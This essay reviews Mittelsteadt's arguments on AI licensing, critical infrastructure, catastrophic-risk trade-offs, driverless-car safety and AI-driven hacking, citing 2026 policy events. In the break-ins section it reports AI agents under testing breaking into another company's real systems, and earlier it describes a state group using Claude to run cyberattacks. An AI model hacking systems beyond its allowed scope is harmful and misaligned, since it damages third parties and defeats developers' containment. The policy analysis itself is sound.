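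A good result is harder to interpret. If testers cannot tell whether they have found everything a model can do, a dangerous model may pass because they missed something. A result can also go out of date. MIRI told the senators that further training can quickly and cheaply undo a model's safety training, so a certificate for a model that anyone can download would be worth little once people had modified it. MIRI also warned that weak implementation could provide "an illusion of safety".

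The evidence therefore supports letting a regulator block models that fail a particular test more than it supports having one certify models that pass. The 2024 bill was closer to a blocking power because it presumed approval. Mittelsteadt's argument is strong against certification but much weaker against a power to block.

His approval of the Food and Drug Administration also supports the case for licensing, because medical devices need permission before sale even though nobody can certify them free of risk either. He can defend treating AI models differently by arguing that the agency approves a device for a particular use. A tester knows what X-ray software is supposed to find, while a general-purpose model has no single job to test. But whether a model helps an amateur make a nerve agent is a fairly definite question too. And the agency's authority depends on controlling entry to the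 market, as the AI Now Institute observes of its power over drug companies.

Testing only the model has another weakness. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, so the model is a poor target for regulation. It adds that rules based on use can be just as burdensome, because they raise costs for the businesses that adopt AI. This complicates Mittelsteadt's position, because he wants AI to spread quickly but would leave much of the regulating to agencies that oversee its users.

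Staged release would keep some of the benefits of wide use while limiting the danger. A developer could give a model that finds software flaws first to people who can repair them, and later to everyone else. In a June 2026 review of a draft federal AI bill, the Cato Institute praised Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations such early access. The senators' tiered licences would also have allowed staged release. But vetted engineers will not use a model the way the public does, so some faults will appear only after general release.

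### The order against Fable 5

The government has already withheld permission without a licensing law. Its export control order of 12 June 2026 covered Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate.

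The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). For 18 days, Anthropic could not in practice offer either model to the public without the department's consent.

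That was quicker than the 90-day review in the senators' bill, but the bill would have given the developer a standard rubric, an explanation and a second review. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says that Anthropic had no due process and that the government relied on potentially questionable legal powers not designed for frontier AI. Cato usually distrusts regulation, but its review also preferred a clear statutory regime to more orders of this kind.

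The episode suggests that developers may not be free to release what they like even without a licensing law. It also turns Mittelsteadt's argument about investment against the status quo, because a company can plan for a 90-day review more easily than for an order that arrives without warning. A licensing law might not solve this, since the government would keep its export control powers unless Congress limited them.

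In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. A licensing agency would have a similar power, so its supporters need to explain what would stop it from punishing a company for its politics.

### Private auditors and voluntary tests

Several proposals would give private experts some of the oversight work. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) suggested that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. They argued that legislatures and public regulators lack the technical knowledge to write good rules, and that companies left to regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to buy this oversight.

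The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the government license auditors but not AI models. According to Cato's review, it would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and a licensed outside auditor would check their work twice a year. Cato worried that companies might capture the licensing system, but thought private auditors could protect a politically unpopular developer from unfounded safety claims.

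Auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they inspect pays them. Bullock expects this to weaken the audits required in Illinois, because companies will prefer the auditor who gives them the least trouble. The federal draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write rules against such conflicts. But Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. The draft might require developers to hire an auditor but not to follow the auditor's advice.

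Bullock still wants a stronger version of the bill, partly because the government cannot build expertise during an emergency. Mittelsteadt had made a similar case for more capable agencies in 2024. The draft would give the center $100 million a year and a secure legal basis, which he had sought for its predecessor. But most of the draft's major provisions would expire after three years.

Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, is more cautious about private regulation. FINRA is the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Frazier would reserve new governance efforts for cases where market failures or legal uncertainty hold back AI research, development or adoption. Supporters of licensing worry more about a market that moves too fast.

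The Trump administration has meanwhile turned to government testing that is voluntary for developers. According to Bullock, an executive order called for a programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate the offensive hacking abilities of frontier models before release. Senior officials said they were even considering mandatory licensing modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.

A compulsory licence would be harder to enact. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, reports support for heavier regulation among members of the Congress elected in November. But the administration wants light-touch regulation and could veto any bill they pass.

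## Weighing catastrophic risk against the cost of regulation

Mittelsteadt's texts follow a fairly consistent method for weighing a possible catastrophe against the cost of preventing it, though he never published a formula. He wants ample evidence before the government gives any one risk great weight. Until then, he would spend money on defences that work against many threats. He also counts the harm to people if a rule keeps safer technology from them.

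Mittelsteadt asks for evidence because he expects today's predictions to be wrong. In his October 2024 programme, he wrote that the main AI worries of the future are unlikely to match those that legislators try to predict now. An agency that spends its budget on one feared threat may have little left for the one that occurs. He prefers what he calls "threat-agnostic" capacity, such as a complete catalogue of software flaws. Fixing a flaw protects against both human hackers and AI agents, so nobody has to predict which will attack first.

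This works when different threats exploit the same weakness, but a catalogue of software flaws doesn't help against a pathogen. Mittelsteadt also never says how much evidence is ample, so one official could wait for a disaster while another acted on a laboratory result, and both could claim to be following his advice.

### Which infrastructure is critical

Mittelsteadt (2024) thought there was already reason to act in critical infrastructure. *Critical Risks* calls government action there "likely and even warranted", but leaves open whether it should take the form of regulation. One of its examples is the Texas ice storms of February 2021. Nobody lost power for more than three days, yet the official count was 246 deaths. Neither AI nor hackers were involved, but grid failures with other causes can also kill people.

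Mittelsteadt objected to the legal category of "critical infrastructure." A 2001 law defines it as systems so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The definition sets no firm limit, and the government now applies it to 16 sectors. These include energy and water, but also chemicals, a sector whose federal profile lists perfume, bookbinding and vehicle paint.

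The list was this broad because, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government wanted to collect warnings from as many industries as possible. The trouble began when Congress used the same list for regulation, starting with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar then proposed AI rules for critical infrastructure, apparently intending them to be narrow. By Mittelsteadt's reading, their bill could have covered driverless taxis, data centres and hospital equipment.

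Mittelsteadt estimates that the category covers more than half of the economy by adding federal figures for three sectors: chemicals (25 percent), commercial facilities (20 percent) and healthcare (17.4 percent). The 62.4 percent total is doubtful. Chemical manufacturers produce far less than a quarter of the country's output, so the chemicals figure must include industries that merely use chemicals, and the sectors probably overlap. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact share, because a list that includes 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres gives an agency little idea where to start.

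Mittelsteadt wanted Congress to write a much shorter list of systemically important infrastructure, so that protection would go first to the systems whose failure would do the widest damage. He took the idea from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up. The research organisation RAND had since turned the commission's criteria into formulas. He wanted the limits in law because an agency could let its own list grow again.

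Mittelsteadt writes in the same brief that weaknesses in a general-purpose model can pass into the systems others build from it, and a short list does not solve that problem. If a hundred hospitals and power companies use the same flawed model, protecting each of them does not fix the model.

ARI (2026) proposed making AI infrastructure its own critical sector, arguing that existing frameworks do not adequately manage risks across the sector. The largest data centres might also belong on a short list of critical infrastructure, but a whole new sector would add to the sprawl that Mittelsteadt complained about.

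### The Massachusetts testimony

Mittelsteadt made his most direct argument about the harm from delay in a September 2025 written statement to a Massachusetts legislative committee considering AI bills. In the statement, *Bills Related to Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (Mittelsteadt, 2025), he warned that burdensome or conflicting state rules could keep people from using AI that does dangerous jobs better than humans do, and that "lives could be lost" as a result.

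His main example was driving. Motor vehicle crashes killed 44,762 people in the United States in 2023 and led to 5.1 million emergency department visits. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, reported that its cars had 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

His other example was the 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which left thousands of hospitals unable to process transactions and delayed treatment such as chemotherapy. It cost 12 Massachusetts hospitals a combined average of $24,154,000 a day, or about $2 million each. Mittelsteadt hoped that AI would find such weaknesses before attackers did and translate old software into safer programming languages. The attack is also a good argument for his short list, since one company's failure disrupted so many hospitals.

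Both headline figures come from interested parties. Waymo sells the rides, and the hospitals' own association estimated the cost. Some of that cost may have been late payments rather than permanent losses. Mittelsteadt also cited an "external study" by the insurer Swiss Re to support Waymo's figures, but Quartz (2026) describes Waymo's work with Swiss Re as a collaboration.

A bigger weakness is that he doesn't estimate how many deaths any particular rule would cause. The 44,762 deaths are the total for all American driving. To estimate the deaths a Massachusetts bill would cause, one would need to know how long it would delay driverless cars and how quickly people would otherwise have switched to them. Many of the bills he had in mind concerned transparency and might hardly affect cars.

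### Waymo's record and California's permits

The evidence on driverless cars has strengthened since he testified. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82 percent fewer causing any injury. By September the reduction in serious crashes was 95 percent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Waymo estimated that it had prevented 841 injury crashes.

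The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund, did its own study. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that people would typically report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reported that injury crashes were 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. But the sample was modest, at about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's advantage was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, while its cars did slightly worse than people in Austin, based on very little data.

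Nobody can yet measure with much confidence how driverless cars affect traffic deaths. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so 44,762 deaths is roughly 1.4 per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about four deaths over that distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Serious injuries are common enough to compare, so they are a sensible substitute.

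California complicates the example because it does require permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may test or operate cars with nobody at the wheel, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. In October 2023 the department suspended Cruise's permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, while its rival Waymo kept operating.

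Waymo, Mittelsteadt's best example of safer AI, developed partly under prior approval. California's permit requirements may have slowed Waymo, but they did not stop it from building a service in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Arizona requires much less of self-driving car companies, and Waymo's safety advantage was larger in Phoenix than in San Francisco. However, the two cities' streets differ too much to attribute that gap to the permits.

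The crash figures depend on regulation as well. Federal officials require operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, and Waymo times its updates to match, but the IIHS wants a better federal monitoring system. A reporting rule like this suits Mittelsteadt's method because he asks for ample evidence, which somebody has to collect.

### When the harm is rare

The main objection to Mittelsteadt's method is that it suits frequent harms, such as car crashes, much better than rare, irreversible disasters. Kolt (2024), in the Washington University Law Review, calls societal-scale AI harms "black swans." One of his examples is drug-discovery software, which people can repurpose to design chemical weapons.

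It is difficult to weigh catastrophic risk against the harms of regulation. Suppose a rule causes 500 deaths a year by delaying safer cars and medicines, but also halves the yearly chance of an AI-aided disaster. The expected number of lives it saves each year is half the original chance of the disaster multiplied by the number of people the disaster would kill.

| Assumed yearly chance | Can people stop the disaster early? | Deaths if it happens | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay | Result |
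|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | No | 1,000,000 | 50 | 500 | Rule costs more lives |
| 1 in 100 | No | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 500 | Rule saves more lives |
| 1 in 100 | Yes | 10,000 | 50 | 500 | Rule costs more lives |

For the disaster that nobody can stop, the risk balances the cost of regulation at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. Experience will not show for a long time whether the actual chance is higher or lower. Ten years without a disaster are about 90 percent likely if the yearly chance is 1 in 100, and 99.9 percent likely if it is 1 in 10,000, so a regulator would learn very little from them. Someone who waits for ample evidence is in practice treating the chance as small.

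Mittelsteadt could reasonably reply that halving the risk is a generous assumption, given his doubts about laboratory tests. If the rule reduced the risk by only 1 percent, the yearly chance would have to be 1 in 20 before the rule did more good than harm. The 500 deaths are irreversible too, but a legislature can repeal a bad rule after a few years, an option it wouldn't have with an epidemic.

The calculation also shows the value of early warning. In the last row of the table, people stop the disaster after one percent of the deaths have occurred, and that change alone reverses the answer. Better detection and response, which Mittelsteadt wanted for cyberattacks, can therefore weaken the case for a restrictive rule.

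Courts would also struggle with such risks. *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a Lawfare paper, notes that AI harms can be systemic, hard to trace to a cause, or still in the future, which makes them difficult for ordinary liability law to handle. But the paper warns that risk regulation has problems already known from other fields.

### Biology and the novices

A trial from February 2026 supports Mittelsteadt's caution about acting on a feared risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices do laboratory work, some of them with help from AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. A beginner may fail to carry out a procedure even when a model explains it well.

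If Congress had restricted models in 2025 on the assumption that they already turned novices into capable laboratory workers, this trial would have weakened the case for those restrictions. But it tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Its results for novices also don't show what a trained biologist could do with the same help. The trial is a good reason to keep measuring, since it is only weak evidence that the next models will be equally unhelpful.

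### Mittelsteadt's cyber warning

In late 2025 Mittelsteadt took the risk of AI-run cyberattacks very seriously. Anthropic had announced on 13 November that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack up to thirty organisations. AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the attacks. A few of the attacks seem to have succeeded.

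In Digital Spirits' *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste*, Mittelsteadt compared the AI-orchestrated hacking to the Soviet satellite launch of 1957 and called the attackers' abilities "a floor, not a ceiling". He complained that Washington had moved on within a month. The post mentions a House hearing, which Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* dates to 17 December.

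Skilled hackers are scarce, and each can attack only so many targets at once. Mittelsteadt argued that AI could remove both limits and let people with little skill attempt attacks that once needed experts. It could also take away the time defenders have to repair their software. He cited a figure that 32 percent of exploits in the first half of 2025 appeared within 24 hours of the flaw's disclosure. For the rest, defenders had longer, sometimes years, and he feared that AI would eliminate that extra time.

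He reached this view on limited evidence, largely Anthropic's account of its own product. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reported that experts had questions about that account, and Mittelsteadt himself noted that Anthropic had not given enough detail to judge how advanced the exploits were. He had supporting research on other systems, but he was willing to call for urgent action before a catastrophe had occurred, so he requires less evidence in practice than his stated position suggests.

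Mittelsteadt still favoured mostly defensive measures. He wanted the government to invest in understanding what models can do and how to protect against them. He pointed out that small, cheap models with the right supporting software could carry out multi-stage attacks in simulations about half the time, and a licence that applied only to the largest models would not cover them.

But in December 2025 Mittelsteadt objected when the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, because he thought they would help Chinese groups train models and run attacks. A year earlier, he had criticized heavy export controls in the same newsletter. Export controls require permission in advance, so he accepted at least one such requirement when he thought the danger was serious enough.

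### The break-ins of 2026

His forecast about cyber capabilities held up well. In July 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems (Barrett 2026, *Making Sense of AI Dread?*). Tews (2026), in *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?*, concluded from incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic that AI can find and exploit flaws faster than companies can patch them. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, though nobody was actively defending it.

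These events are harder for the rest of his programme to address. The agents broke into real systems while developers were testing them, so the harm did not depend on a customer misusing a released model. Rules about conduct work best against deliberate acts. American anti-hacking law mainly covers intentional access, and a developer whose test goes wrong may not have intended any. Victims might sue for negligence, but only after the harm had occurred.

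A check just before release would also have come too late, as MIRI had warned in 2024. Rules for this danger would have to cover how developers contain and monitor models during testing. A government can require such precautions without licensing the finished model.

None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, which fits Mittelsteadt's view that people learn from failures and repair them. But they show that failures can start in a developer's own laboratory.

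### Light-touch advocates after Mythos

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had already divided people who favour light regulation. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities and offered it only through Project Glasswing. The White House set up voluntary testing in June, and the order against Anthropic's models came less than two weeks later. According to Lawfare, officials also kept OpenAI from publicly releasing its latest model until the end of the month.

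Some advocates thought the danger justified a change. Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) rejects doing nothing in its title and points out that large companies and senior financial officials took the threat seriously. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) discusses a post by Dean Ball, by then at the same foundation, on how to reconcile the case against broad rules set in advance with cyber and biological risks that are hard to dismiss. The article considers whether a proposed fix addresses the point where the risk arises.

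The Civitas Institute also saw a need for new policy. It cited British tests in which Mythos and an OpenAI model could have helped an unsophisticated attacker do extensive damage. It wanted Congress to take the lead, because executive orders may lack clear legal authority and may not last.

The reaction at Cato was cooler. Londono warned that if the administration abandoned its light touch now, it would probably impose even harsher rules when more powerful models arrived. The warning about panic is fair, but more powerful models might need stricter rules. Huddleston (2026) argued in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that there were better ways to deal with the risks than shutting down innovation.

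Several security researchers argued for putting defence first, as Mittelsteadt had in 2024. CSET's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) called for a long-term national cybersecurity strategy, arguing that blocking models is not a lasting answer. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that efforts to keep models away from attackers would divert money and attention from repairing weak systems. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, a response to the administration's idea of compulsory vetting before release, also treated weak infrastructure as the larger problem.

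Blocking and repairing can also work together, as in a staged release. Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, some of them decades old, and holding it back gave companies some of the time for repairs that Mittelsteadt had feared AI would take away.
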